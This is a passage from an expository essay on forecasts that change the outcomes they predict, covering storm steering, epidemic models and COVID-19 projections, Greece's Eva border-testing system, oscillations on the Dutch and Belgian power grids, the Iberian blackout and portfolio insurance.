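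Suppose a storm hits a certain town in 1 of 100 simulations without steering and in 5 of 100 with it. If the steered storm then hits the town, the chance that it would have missed without steering is at least four in five. A court might find that persuasive, but the figure is reliable only if the model correctly predicts how a storm responds to steering, and nobody has been able to check that against a real storm. The town and the operator could each present a model that supports their side.

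The people who benefit from steering would be harder to identify than the people who lose. If steering cuts the chance of a direct hit on a city from 30% to 10%, the storm would have missed 70% of the time anyway, so when it misses, no resident can tell whether the operator saved their house. The people the storm does hit know what they lost, so an operator could reduce the expected damage and still receive only complaints.

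Steering a storm would be harder if two countries on its path wanted it to go in different directions, because each would have to forecast the other's pushes. In the Lorenz-63 experiments, pushes much smaller than the observation error were enough to steer the system. If the same were true of the atmosphere, a country might not be able to detect a rival's intervention, and might suspect one whenever a storm turned towards its coast. Countries would then find it hard to trust an unmonitored agreement not to interfere.

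### Blame, bans and the ENMOD treaty

People can suspect forecasters of steering storms even if no one is able to. According to *Fighting Hurricane Misinformation*, an article in a magazine of student writing from the University of Southern California's engineering school, many meteorologists were accused of steering the hurricanes of 2024, and some reported threats of violence. Their forecasts had been unusually accurate, which can look like evidence of control to someone who already suspects it.

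In July 2025, floods in the Texas Hill Country killed more than 130 people. Two days earlier, the company Rainmaker had seeded clouds in another part of Texas, and many people online blamed it for the floods. Meteorologists replied that seeding can draw a little more rain from suitable clouds but cannot create a storm of that size. As in 1947, the accusation rested on timing. The rebuttal was stronger this time because it relied on evidence of how much rain seeding can produce, not just on a similar storm from the past.

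Some US states had already moved to ban weather modification, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Florida's law makes it a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. After the Texas floods, a member of Congress proposed a nationwide ban. Such laws prevent disputes over who diverted a storm, at least within the state, but they also rule out the repeated field trials that could show what seeding does. They do not apply in neighbouring states or countries, where interventions can have effects across the border.

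The main international rule is the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977. It followed revelations that the United States had used cloud seeding as a weapon; records published by the U.S. Senate list rainmaking flights over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972. ENMOD prohibits members from using environmental modification against one another for military or other hostile purposes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, but it expressly allows peaceful uses.

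A government that pushed a hurricane away from its own coast and into a neighbour's would probably say that its purpose was peaceful, and ENMOD does not provide compensation for accidents. If the government denied steering the storm, the neighbour would first have to prove that the storm had not turned by itself. Huang and colleagues accept that steering whole weather systems would require new institutions, and they want researchers to develop these with the affected countries before anyone attempts it. Huang told Gizmodo that their first field experiment would steer a storm that stays over the open ocean, far from any populated coast. Project Cirrus chose its hurricane for much the same reason.

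## Epidemics: forecasts that people and governments respond to

Epidemics, unlike the paths of storms, are already reflexive, because people and governments respond to forecasts in ways that can change how the disease spreads. Epidemiologists have tried to include this response in their models and to state their projections in a form that remains useful when people respond.

### One peak, a plateau or repeated waves

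The basic epidemic model divides a population into the susceptible, who can still catch the disease, the infected, and the recovered, who are immune. Let S and I be the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected. Each day,

new infections = β S I

recoveries = γ I

where β is how many people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and 1/γ is the average length of an infection in days. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of people an average infected person infects when nobody is immune. Infections grow as long as R₀S is above 1. If R₀ is 3, they peak when a third of the population is still susceptible, then decline because infected people mostly meet people who are immune. The result is a single peak.

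Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let people cut their contacts as deaths rise. New infections per day become

β S I / (1 + (δ/δc)^k)

where δ is the current number of deaths per day, δc is the number at which transmission halves, and k is how sharply people respond around that level. (Their model also includes a short stage in which people are infected but not yet infectious.)

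Take a population of 10 million, with R₀ = 3, δc = 50 deaths a day, k = 2 and a disease that kills 1% of those it infects. At first there are few deaths, people behave normally and infections grow exponentially. As deaths pass 50 a day, contacts fall. Growth stops when each infected person infects one other, and while nearly everyone is still susceptible, that happens when the denominator equals R₀. Solving for δ gives

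δ = δc (R₀ − 1)^(1/k) = 50 × √2 ≈ 71 deaths a day.

If deaths fall below 71, people relax and infections rise again, while if deaths go above 71, people become more careful. The epidemic therefore settles on a plateau of about 7,100 new infections a day, and at that rate it would take two and a half years to infect two-thirds of the population. The danger can therefore continue long after the peak. Weitz and colleagues found such plateaus in several US states in spring 2020. Early versions of an influential American model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, were based on the assumption that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen.

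The plateau depends on people reacting promptly. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose each round is one generation of infections, immunity is negligible, and deaths are proportional to infections. Daily deaths start at 10, and people react either to the current round's deaths or to those of the round before:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
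| Prompt reaction | 10 | 29 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Reaction one round late | 10 | 30 | 86 | 190 | 144 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 60 | 153 |

Because deaths lag behind infections, infections keep growing after they should have prompted caution. People then stay at home in response to deaths that reflect an earlier, larger outbreak, and go out again just as infections are about to rise again. When Weitz and colleagues lengthened the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days in the full model, the waves became larger. Slow reporting would have the same effect, because people would again be reacting to outdated information.

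Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's data on people's movements in 17 states. In most of them, people began to move around more before deaths had peaked, but the model predicted that they would wait until after the peak. The model reproduced this pattern once they added fatigue, with people tiring of restrictions as deaths accumulated. To get a single peak as well, they had to assume that people also made lasting changes, such as wearing masks. They present this as a proof of concept, and other combinations of assumptions might fit equally well.

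Epidemics can come in repeated waves even when nobody responds to them. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) shows this in a model where births supply new susceptible people. In that model, awareness cuts the share of people infected in the long run from 5.8% to 1.6%, but it also makes the waves longer and slower to die out.

The information people react to also matters. *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (2023) found that a stronger response lowers the peak whether people watch overall figures or infections among their own contacts. But it reduces total infections much more when they watch their contacts, because people near an outbreak then act early. A national forecast might therefore relieve hospitals without preventing many infections. In simulations for *Epidemic paradox induced by awareness driven network dynamics* (2024),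 more awareness sometimes even led to a larger epidemic.

### Report 9 and the epidemic that did not happen

In March 2020 Imperial College London's COVID-19 Response Team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. Its best-known projection, quoted by the medical news digest LinksMedicus (2020), was about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in an unmitigated epidemic, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. "Unmitigated" meant that governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own.

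The White House issued national guidelines on social distancing on the day the report came out, and Britain went into lockdown a week later. According to the British government's page for the report, the modelling had informed policy in the UK and other countries. It is harder to establish how much of the policy change the modelling caused, because ministers were also watching hospitals fill up in Italy.

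The United States had recorded more than 200,000 deaths when Weitz and colleagues wrote later in 2020, and the total eventually passed a million. Neither figure confirms or refutes the projection of 2.2 million, because its condition never held. A toll well below 2.2 million is to be expected if the model was right and the measures worked, but also if the model exaggerated the danger. The later deaths don't settle the matter, because the projection did not cover the vaccines and new variants that had arrived by then.

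The projected deaths are for an epidemic in which nobody reacts, but many people would have cut their contacts without a lockdown order. The difference between projected and actual deaths therefore does not show how many lives the lockdowns saved. Weitz and colleagues warn that an analysis that leaves out voluntary changes will attribute the whole reduction to government measures.

The Imperial model also implied that a second wave could follow if governments lifted their restrictions, which was easier to check. Some did, and in some places a second wave came. This supports the model only modestly, because almost any epidemic model predicts a second wave while most people are still susceptible.

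### Projections that depend on a scenario

Report 9's headline numbers were projections of what would happen if nobody did anything. Modellers can make such projections more useful by choosing conditions that might occur and checking afterwards which ones did. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, did this on a large scale. In each round, organisers and health officials usually chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and set a high and a low value for each, which gave four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead, and the organisers combined the results.

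A scenario projection can fail because the scenario did not occur or because the model projected its consequences incorrectly. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored these two sources of error separately for the hub's 14 published rounds.

Of the 19 checkable factors in the scenarios, 14 fell between the high and low values for most of the period or at its end. But in half the rounds, an unanticipated variant took over and made the scenarios obsolete, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Preparing a round took about five of those weeks. The hub did not release one of its rounds because Omicron arrived first.

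Howerton and colleagues judged the models on 31% of the material, keeping only the scenarios closest to what had happened and only the weeks before an unexpected variant took over. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The combined projection's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths 78% of the time, compared with 42% for a typical single model. Combining models clearly helped, but deaths still fell outside the combined projection's intervals more than four times as often as they should have.

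The combined projection also beat a simple forecast that numbers would stay where they were, scoring 58% better for deaths and 46% better for cases. It did worse than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, although those could use newer data. Its most serious weakness was in predicting increases, which are what hospitals most need to be warned about. It identified only 24% of them, while random guessing would have identified about a third.

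People's reactions remained a problem even when the scenario was right. In two rounds the models missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although the organisers' assumptions about how easily the variant spread were sound. Howerton and colleagues list several likely causes, including that people changed their behaviour in response to low case numbers in early summer. The projections did best for the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was fairly stable. Three rounds included scenarios for restrictions and other protective measures, but Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check whether those scenarios had come true.

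This scoring also doesn't show whether the hub was right about a policy's effect. Two of the hub's rounds informed the 2022 US decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. That decision depended on the difference between the scenarios with and without the recommendation. Because the recommendation was made, the projections without it are now as untestable as Report 9's.

### What the Illinois model left out

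The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign reopened in August 2020 with one of the country's most ambitious testing programmes. *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind the programme, which simulated students going to classes, cafés and parties. In the model, each infected person would infect about three others without precautions. Masks and distancing alone left that number above 1, adding two tests a week cut it to 0.35, and adding contact tracing and an app that warned people of exposure cut it to 0.19.

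According to an article in the Deccan Herald, the modellers accounted for parties by assuming that more than 7,000 students would party three times a week. But they also assumed that anyone who tested positive would isolate.

The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University's COVID-19 predictions* (2020) gives the projected number of cases for the whole semester as 700, while KFF Health News' *Students' Mass Migration Back to College Gets a Failing Grade* gives it as fewer than 500. Both figures are far below the 2,645 cases the university had found by 12 October, less than two months after students began to return. Some students had attended or hosted parties after learning that they were infected. Others ignored calls from the health department or tried to get around the app that controlled entry to buildings.

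The forecast was close on how many students would arrive already infected. The modellers expected several hundred, and tests between 12 and 23 August found 288 cases. That number depended on how common the virus was in the places students came from, and their behaviour on campus could hardly change it. The forecast for the semester, however, depended on how students would respond to a test result. The model had no data on this, just as the navigation app has no data on how many drivers will take its advice.

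Low average compliance does not fully explain the outbreak. The main simulation assumed that everyone complied with testing, isolation and quarantine, but Ranoa and colleagues report that with 60% compliance the model still predicted that each infected person would infect only 0.5 others on average. They later estimated that actual compliance was mostly between 50% and 70%, yet cases rose sharply. Compliance may have been lower at the start, and the estimate depends on how many infections came from outside the campus. It probably also mattered who broke the rules, which a compliance rate does not measure. One infected student who hosts a party can do more harm than many healthy students who skip a test.

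The university then restricted undergraduates to essential activities for two weeks, tested those in the worst-affected buildings three times a week and isolated infected students faster. The share of people testing positive fell from 2.86% on 30 August to 0.25% on 12 September. Ranoa and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each measure contributed.

The programme may have been a success even though the forecast failed. The university carried out more than a million tests that autumn and recorded no COVID-19 hospitalisations or deaths in its community. Nigel Goldenfeld, one of the lead modellers, said the model's main purpose was to help administrators choose precautions. The modelling led them to test students twice a week instead of once, a recommendation that did not depend on predicting the number of cases correctly. The frequent tests also revealed the outbreak early enough for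 the university to respond.

### Eva: choosing whom to test at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with enough tests for only about one arrival in six. From 6 August until the end of October, a system called Eva decided how to distribute them across 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Eva used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its choices by observing the results of earlier ones. Its designers reported the results in *Nature* in 2021, and Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, explain how it worked:

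1. Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving its origin, destination and members' ages.
2. Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country and sometimes by region, and estimated the infection rate of each type from the last two weeks of tests.
3. Each morning it allocated the day's tests, about 5,400 in the peak season, among the types expected at each port.
4. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

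Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw results for a small country meant little. Eva combined them with the average for all types:

estimate = (S₀ × average rate + n × observed rate) / (S₀ + n)

Here n is the number of recent tests on that type, and S₀ is the weight given to the average. Suppose S₀ is 300 and the average rate is 0.2%. If one of 50 travellers from a country tests positive, the observed rate is 2% but the estimate is 0.46%. If 100 of 5,000 test positive, the observed rate is still 2%, but the estimate rises to 1.9%.

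Eva had to balance exploitation, which means using current estimates to find as many infections as possible, against exploration, which means testing where the estimates are uncertain to improve them. If it had tested only the types with the highest estimated rates, it would soon have had no recent results for the others, and would have missed an outbreak that began in one of their countries. Eva therefore scored each type by combining its estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about it, and tested the types with the highest scores first.

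The delay in laboratory results made this harder. Eva would keep allocating tests to a type with an uncertain rate for up to two days, until the first results came back. Bastani and colleagues solved this by having Eva reduce its uncertainty about a type as soon as it allocated a test. On data for 1 September, Eva without this correction would have tested more than half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the correction, it tested nearly everyone from the second country and few from the first.

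In the peak season of August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In the off-peak season it found 1.36 times as many. Compared with policies that chose travellers by their country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, Eva found 25% to 45% more in the peak season and 9% to 14% more in the off-peak season.

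According to Exemplars in Global Health, the researchers compared Eva's results with modelled scenarios. Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva. To illustrate such a comparison, suppose 3,000 travellers arrive from country A, where 0.4% are infected, and 7,000 from country B, where 0.1% are. With 1,000 tests, a system that tests 900 people from A and 100 from B would find an average of 3.7 infections. Random testing would reach about 300 people from A and 700 from B and find an average of 1.9.

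The calculation requires an infection rate for country B, which the system has only because it used some tests there. Exploration therefore provides data for evaluating a policy as well as improving it. This kind of exploration is safer than switching off a grid's backup generators on randomly chosen days, because testing a low-risk traveller risks little. The data can still be sparse. In the example, 100 tests a day in country B would find one infected traveller every ten days, so the estimate for random testing would be rough.

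Eva found more infections at the border, but this result does not show how many infections it prevented inside Greece, which returned to lockdown when the tourist season ended.

Eva had at most the third level of control authority, since it allocated tests within a budget that people had set. Officials could see its estimates and allocations on a dashboard, and they kept the decisions with larger consequences, such as where to send mobile testing teams within Greece. Those decisions also included when to require a negative test from everyone arriving from a particular country, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute.

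To make those decisions, officials needed estimates they could understand. Bastani and colleagues tried a more complex machine-learning method on about 67,000 test results, then added one invented positive case from one country. The estimate for an unrelated country, which had been high enough to justify discussing new travel rules, fell by 81%, and another country's estimate rose by 504%. Eva's simpler formula avoided such swings.

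Eva's task was easier than managing an epidemic because results came back within two days, each action was also a measurement, and travellers could do little to change their infection rate in response to being selected. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, describes a few other uses of reinforcement learning to allocate resources in epidemics, where feedback is often slower.

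Officials' decisions could still introduce reflexivity. If Greece required travellers from a country to test negative before leaving home, fewer would arrive infected, and Eva's estimate for that country would fall even if the outbreak there was as bad as before. An official who took the lower figure as a sign of improvement might then lift the requirement too early.

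## Power grids: automatic responses to a shared signal

Greek officials had days to notice that their border rules were changing Eva's estimates, but machines on an electricity grid can respond to a published figure within a minute.

A grid stores almost no energy, so generators must supply what consumers are using at every moment. If they supply too little, they slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level (50 hertz in Europe), and if they supply too much, the frequency rises. Large deviations make equipment disconnect to prevent damage, which can black out a whole region. Grid operators correct smaller mismatches with reserves, which are plants and batteries that raise or lower their output on request.

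The imbalance price passes on the cost of these corrections. Companies that buy or sell electricity submit schedules, and any company that departs from its schedule over a 15-minute period settles the difference at this price. When the grid is short of power, companies that delivered too little pay the price, and those that delivered extra usually receive it. In Belgium it can reach €400 per megawatt-hour during severe shortages, according to Tolstrup and colleagues. At that price, a battery that delivers an unscheduled 10 megawatt-hours earns €4,000. TenneT's *Electricity market* explains that operators use the term "passive balancing" when a company departs from its schedule on purpose to help the grid.

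### When price and demand chase each other

Households could respond to real-time prices too. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed what would happen if a grid passed wholesale prices straight on to consumers. The simplest version of their model is a loop:

1. The operator assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one.
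2. It sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed to meet that demand.
3. Consumers see the price and adjust how much they use.
4. The operator uses the new demand as its next forecast.

If S(p) is the amount that producers supply at price p, and D(p) is the amount that consumers use, the loop is

S(next price) = D(current price).

A high price reduces demand, low demand leads to a low price, and the low price brings demand back. Whether these swings die out depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if

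largest value, over all prices, of |elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply| < 1.

Suppose the elasticity of supply is 1 and the price starts 10% too high. If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, demand falls by about 5%, so the next price is about 5% too low, and the one after that about 2.5% too high. If the elasticity of demand is −1.5, the next price is about 15% too low, and the swings keep growing. The ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity plays the same role as the feedback gain in repeated forecasts.

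The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a market that violates it at some prices may still be stable. The model also leaves out congested power lines and limits on what generators can produce. Near those limits, a higher price brings little extra supply, so the elasticity of supply falls and the ratio rises. The loop is therefore probably least stable when the grid is already under strain.

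Roozbehani and colleagues warned that storage and devices that adjust their own consumption would make demand more elastic and prices more volatile. An operator would also struggle to check the condition in advance, because producers' offers reveal their costs but consumers don't report how they would respond to each price.

### The Dutch oscillations

For years, passive balancing helped the Dutch grid by reducing the reserves that TenneT had to buy. Then owners of solar parks, wind farms and batteries joined in, and their equipment could change its output much faster than a gas plant could. In November 2024 TenneT reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Netherlands shares one frequency with most of continental Europe, and TenneT warned that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent" (quoted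 in Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*).

The evidence that reactions to the published data caused the swings is circumstantial but fairly strong. Netbeheer Nederland shows a morning on which the national imbalance swung by 1 gigawatt between 8 and 10 o'clock. In those two hours, meters at four large sites recorded rapid switching on and off, too closely synchronised for the weather to be a likely cause. The swings occurred mostly when the price for reducing output was low, which is when owners of solar parks and wind farms gain most by switching off. The trade associations that opposed a cap on response speeds accepted that fast equipment had caused the swings.

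The typical swing within a 15-minute period rose from about 40 megawatts in late 2023 to about 60 in the summer of 2024. TenneT's reserves respond more slowly than the equipment causing the swings, so the reserves could not absorb them.

On 3 December 2024 TenneT increased the delay before it publishes the balance figure from two minutes to five. It called this temporary and intended to reverse it once the swings were manageable. It also increased its reserves and redesigned the controller that activates them automatically. One aim was to activate less reserve power while the imbalance is swinging, since reserves called up during a shortage may arrive after batteries have already turned the shortage into a surplus.

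The operators did not expect their proposed speed limit to be enough by itself. It would have let most installations change their output by at most 20% of capacity per minute, with a ceiling of 100 megawatts per minute for the largest. They were also considering suspending publication during oscillations, publishing every 30 seconds instead of every minute, or telling companies how strongly the grid was oscillating. The first option would give companies less information and the other two would give them more, which suggests the operators were unsure what would calm the market.

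They withdrew the speed limit in January 2026, and the available figures don't show whether the other measures worked. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, counts the minutes each year in which the frequency is more than 0.05 hertz from 50, with a target of at most 15,000 for continental Europe. ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives a total of 14,670 for 2024, and its *ALFC report 2025* gives 13,922 for 2025. The total fell by about 5%, but it covers the whole continent, and many things besides Dutch batteries affect it.

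### How delay turns a correction into an overshoot

Old information is one cause of overshoot, because batteries that see a figure from several minutes ago keep correcting a shortage after they have already removed it. Delaying the information may therefore seem a strange way to calm the grid.

Suppose a power plant fails and leaves the grid 300 megawatts short. Every minute, the batteries change their combined output by a fixed share of the latest published imbalance and keep earlier changes in place. Nothing else on the grid responds.

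| Age of the figure | Share corrected each minute | Largest surplus that follows | Next shortage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | None | None | Settles |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 225 MW | 169 MW | Swings die out |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 675 MW | 1,388 MW | Swings grow |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 180 MW | 103 MW | Swings die out |

With a current figure, the batteries halve the shortage every minute and never overshoot. If the figure is five minutes old, they don't react for the first five minutes. They then remove the shortage in two minutes, but the page still shows 300 megawatts missing, so they keep adding power and create a surplus more than twice the original shortage.

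For a figure that is d minutes old, the swings die out only if the share corrected each minute is below

2 sin(π / (4d + 2)).

The limit is 200% for a current figure, 62% for one that is two minutes old and 28% for one that is five minutes old. TenneT's longer delay would therefore have made the oscillations worse if companies had kept responding as strongly as before. It could help only by making companies respond less. Old figures are a poorer guide to the final price, so reacting to them is riskier, and some owners may decide not to. In the last row of the table, the response is weak enough that the swings are smaller than in the second row, despite the longer delay.

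Real batteries have a maximum output, so growing swings eventually level off. If fewer owners react, the swings will be smaller, even if they never die out. A longer delay also makes the swings slower, which gives TenneT's reserves more time to counteract them. At the limit of stability, one full cycle takes 4d + 2 minutes, where d is the delay in minutes, so a two-minute delay gives a 10-minute cycle and a five-minute delay gives a 22-minute cycle.

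### Why companies keep overreacting

Companies lose money when they turn a shortage into a surplus, so they might learn to hold back. Lips and Lens tested this with a game between two companies. A power plant failure leaves the grid 200 megawatts short, and each company can add 150 megawatts. If only one reacts, the shortage shrinks to 50 megawatts and that company makes a profit, g. If both react, they create a surplus of 100 megawatts and each makes a loss, l. A company that does nothing makes neither a profit nor a loss.

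The best outcome for the grid is for exactly one company to react, but the companies can't count on this unless they coordinate. Suppose instead that each reacts with probability p. A company that reacts can then expect to earn

(1 − p)g − pl,

which is zero when p = g/(g + l). At that point neither company can do better by changing its behaviour, and both react at once with probability p². Lips and Lens calculated g and l by simulating a grid with the characteristics of Germany's. With the Dutch pricing rule, their values give these chances that both react:

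| Reaction starts after | Fast equipment (full power in 15 seconds) | Slow equipment (full power in 5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13% | 19% |
| 5 minutes | 25% | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 35% | 50% |

The companies expect to earn nothing on average from this behaviour, yet in the worst case they overreact to half of all disturbances.

In this model, later reactions and slower equipment both make overreaction more likely, the opposite of what TenneT intended when it lengthened its delay and sought a speed limit. This is probably because the two companies share one price for the whole 15-minute period. An overreaction that starts late affects less of the period and costs less, so companies are more willing to risk it. The result doesn't prove that TenneT was wrong, because the effect of equipment speed was small and the model has only two companies of fixed size. It therefore can't capture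 whether a longer delay would discourage some of a large crowd from taking part.

Lips and Lens also let the companies learn from repeated play. In their example, one company came to react almost every time and the other rarely. Their strategies settled down, but overreactions continued, occurring in more than half of the rounds with some learning rules. The companies had no reason to change because they were satisfied with their overall earnings. Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing, and that better rules can reduce but not remove it.

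*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* estimates how much passive balancing the Belgian grid can absorb before it does more harm than good. The simulation replays 2023 with extra batteries that charge or discharge at full power when the latest published price crosses a threshold. With 200 megawatts of these batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. With more, the savings shrank, and from 450 megawatts onwards costs were higher than with no extra batteries. The owners still profited from reacting at that point, so they had no financial reason to stop.

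The thresholds are uncertain because the simulation leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries and its batteries don't adjust for their own effect on the price. But the general pattern was the same under three price formulas. A formula that averages the prices of different reserves, instead of taking the most extreme one, kept costs lowest at 300 megawatts and above, but it also gives companies a weaker incentive to help when help is needed.

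The problem arises partly because companies settle their imbalances over 15 minutes, while the grid has to balance every second. In the Belgian simulation, imbalances measured each minute grew as more batteries reacted, but the 15-minute averages hardly changed because surpluses and shortages cancelled out. A battery earns the same for delivering 30 megawatts in the last five minutes of a period as for delivering 10 megawatts throughout. Tolstrup and colleagues note that batteries can wait for those final minutes, when the likely price is clearer, and that many doing so at once can cause large deviations. The Belgian grid operator, Elia, is considering limits on how fast batteries can change their output. It also plans to publish price forecasts to guide companies' reactions and avoid oscillations.

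### Publishing a price that allows for the response

A price forecast that ignores companies' reactions could cause the same trouble as the balance figure. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues, 2024) presents the method described earlier, which tests candidate prices on simulated batteries. The method is designed to publish, every minute, the price that will apply at the end of the 15-minute period. Each search takes about ten seconds on a laptop.

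The 20.4% gain in accuracy under ideal conditions assumed exact knowledge of how the imbalance would develop and how the batteries would respond. Most of this gain did not come from anticipating the batteries' responses. Accuracy improved by 16.9% even when the simulation contained no responding batteries, because Belgium's current method uses only the imbalance so far.

The more realistic figure of 12.8% comes from a test in which the method had to forecast the imbalance but still had an exact model of how the batteries would respond. An operator would not have such a model, so Pavirani and colleagues also tested the method with an incorrect one. Accuracy barely fell when the size of the modelled response was wrong, but it fell sharply when the direction was wrong. This is encouraging because an operator can predict the direction of a response to a high price more easily than its size.

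The grid switched between shortage and surplus less often under the new method, which is the clearest sign that the method reduces overshooting. With 250 megawatts of responding batteries, the rate fell from 1.57 switches per 15-minute period under the current method to 0.75. The average size of the imbalance barely changed, though, and all of these results come from simulations of ten days in 2023.

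An operator could also choose prices for their effect instead of their accuracy. Pavirani and colleagues tried this by rewarding the method for reducing the imbalance. When that was its sole goal, it cut the average imbalance by only about 8 megawatts more, while the average price error rose from about €19 to €53 per megawatt-hour. Companies that lost money by following such prices would probably stop trusting them, and the operator would then lose its influence over the batteries.

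### Random delays for car chargers

Besides changing the signal, another way to prevent a synchronised response is to make devices respond at different times. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start charging or change their rate in response to a signal. Manufacturers must make it possible to extend the maximum to 30 minutes, and owners can override the delay.

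Suppose 100,000 cars are set to charge at 7 kilowatts when a cheap night rate begins at half past midnight. If they all started at once, demand would jump by 700 megawatts. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 70 megawatts per minute, which gives generators time to respond. The chargers don't need to coordinate with each other, and a driver who leaves in the morning will hardly notice the wait. Random delays could also be used for the batteries in the Jülich study, which disturbed the grid by running routine checks at the same moment.

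Random delays spread the response out but don't reduce its eventual size, so 100,000 chargers still add 700 megawatts. They work best when the signal is predictable and stays the same for hours. They would suit the Dutch balance figure less well. If a shortage can become a surplus within ten minutes, a battery that waits up to ten minutes may discharge when the grid needs it to charge.

### The Iberian blackout

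Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout involved a different shared signal, the voltage of the grid itself. People in control rooms, not an AI system, chose how to run the grid, and conventional protection devices disconnected power plants when they detected too high a voltage.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows and voltages twice swung back and forth every few seconds for several minutes. Operators in Spain and France responded by reducing Spanish exports to France, reconnecting power lines inside Spain and changing how a direct-current link between the countries was running. These measures calmed the oscillations but also pushed the voltage up, because a high-voltage line tends to raise the voltage around it when it carries little power. Reducing exports left some lines with less to carry, and reconnecting others spread the same power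 over more lines.

ENTSO-E's expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026, confirmed this side effect but attributed the blackout to several interacting factors, including poor voltage control. Many solar and wind plants were running in a mode that did not adjust to the voltage, and some conventional plants did less to hold it down than the operator expected. The last large oscillation ended about ten minutes before the collapse, and voltages stayed within Spain's operating limits for most of that time. The operators' measures are therefore best seen as having reduced the safety margin.

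The final collapse took less than half a minute. As the voltage rose, protection devices disconnected plants to keep them from being damaged, but some of those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down. Losing the plants' output also reduced the load on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage further, and more plants disconnected until the grid shut down. In the Dutch oscillations, each response overcorrected the imbalance, whereas in Spain each disconnection raised the voltage further.

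## Markets: many traders acting on similar models

Falling prices can make traders sell, which lowers prices further, in a loop like the one that shut down the Spanish grid.

The strength of this loop depends on price impact, the amount by which a trade moves the price. Someone who sells a large block of shares runs out of buyers at the going price and has to accept less for the rest. In the simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), each share sold lowers a $100 price by $0.0004 in calm conditions, so selling 300 shares at once lowers it by 12 cents. Price impact rises when prices swing, because buyers become cautious.

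### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton showed how to price an option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. They argued that a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by holding shares and cash and adjusting the mix as the share price moves, so the option should cost as much as the mix. An option to sell at a fixed price works like insurance against a fall in the share's price. The finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein used this method to create portfolio insurance, a product that let large funds imitate such an option instead of buying one.

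Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to end with at least $88 million. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a share costs $100, that its price moves by $10 in each of two periods, and that cash earns no interest. If the price falls twice, the recipe works like this:

| Share price | Fund's value | Trade | Shares held afterwards | Cash held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100m | Start | $72.5m | $27.5m |
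| $90 | $92.75m | Sell $22.5m of shares | $42.75m | $50m |
| $80 | $88m | None | $38m | $50m |

The fund reaches its floor exactly. If the price instead recovers from $90 to $100, the fund ends with $97.5 million, and the missing $2.5 million is the cost of the insurance. If the price rises first, the fund follows the recipe by buying more shares. It therefore always trades in the direction the price has just moved.

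The recipe depends on the sale at $90. If the price drops from $100 to $80 before the fund can trade, the fund ends with $85.5 million and misses its floor. The theory rules this out by assuming continuous trading, in which prices never jump and anyone can trade at every price along the way without affecting it. This assumption may be close enough to the truth for one small fund, but it is much less realistic when many large funds must sell at once.

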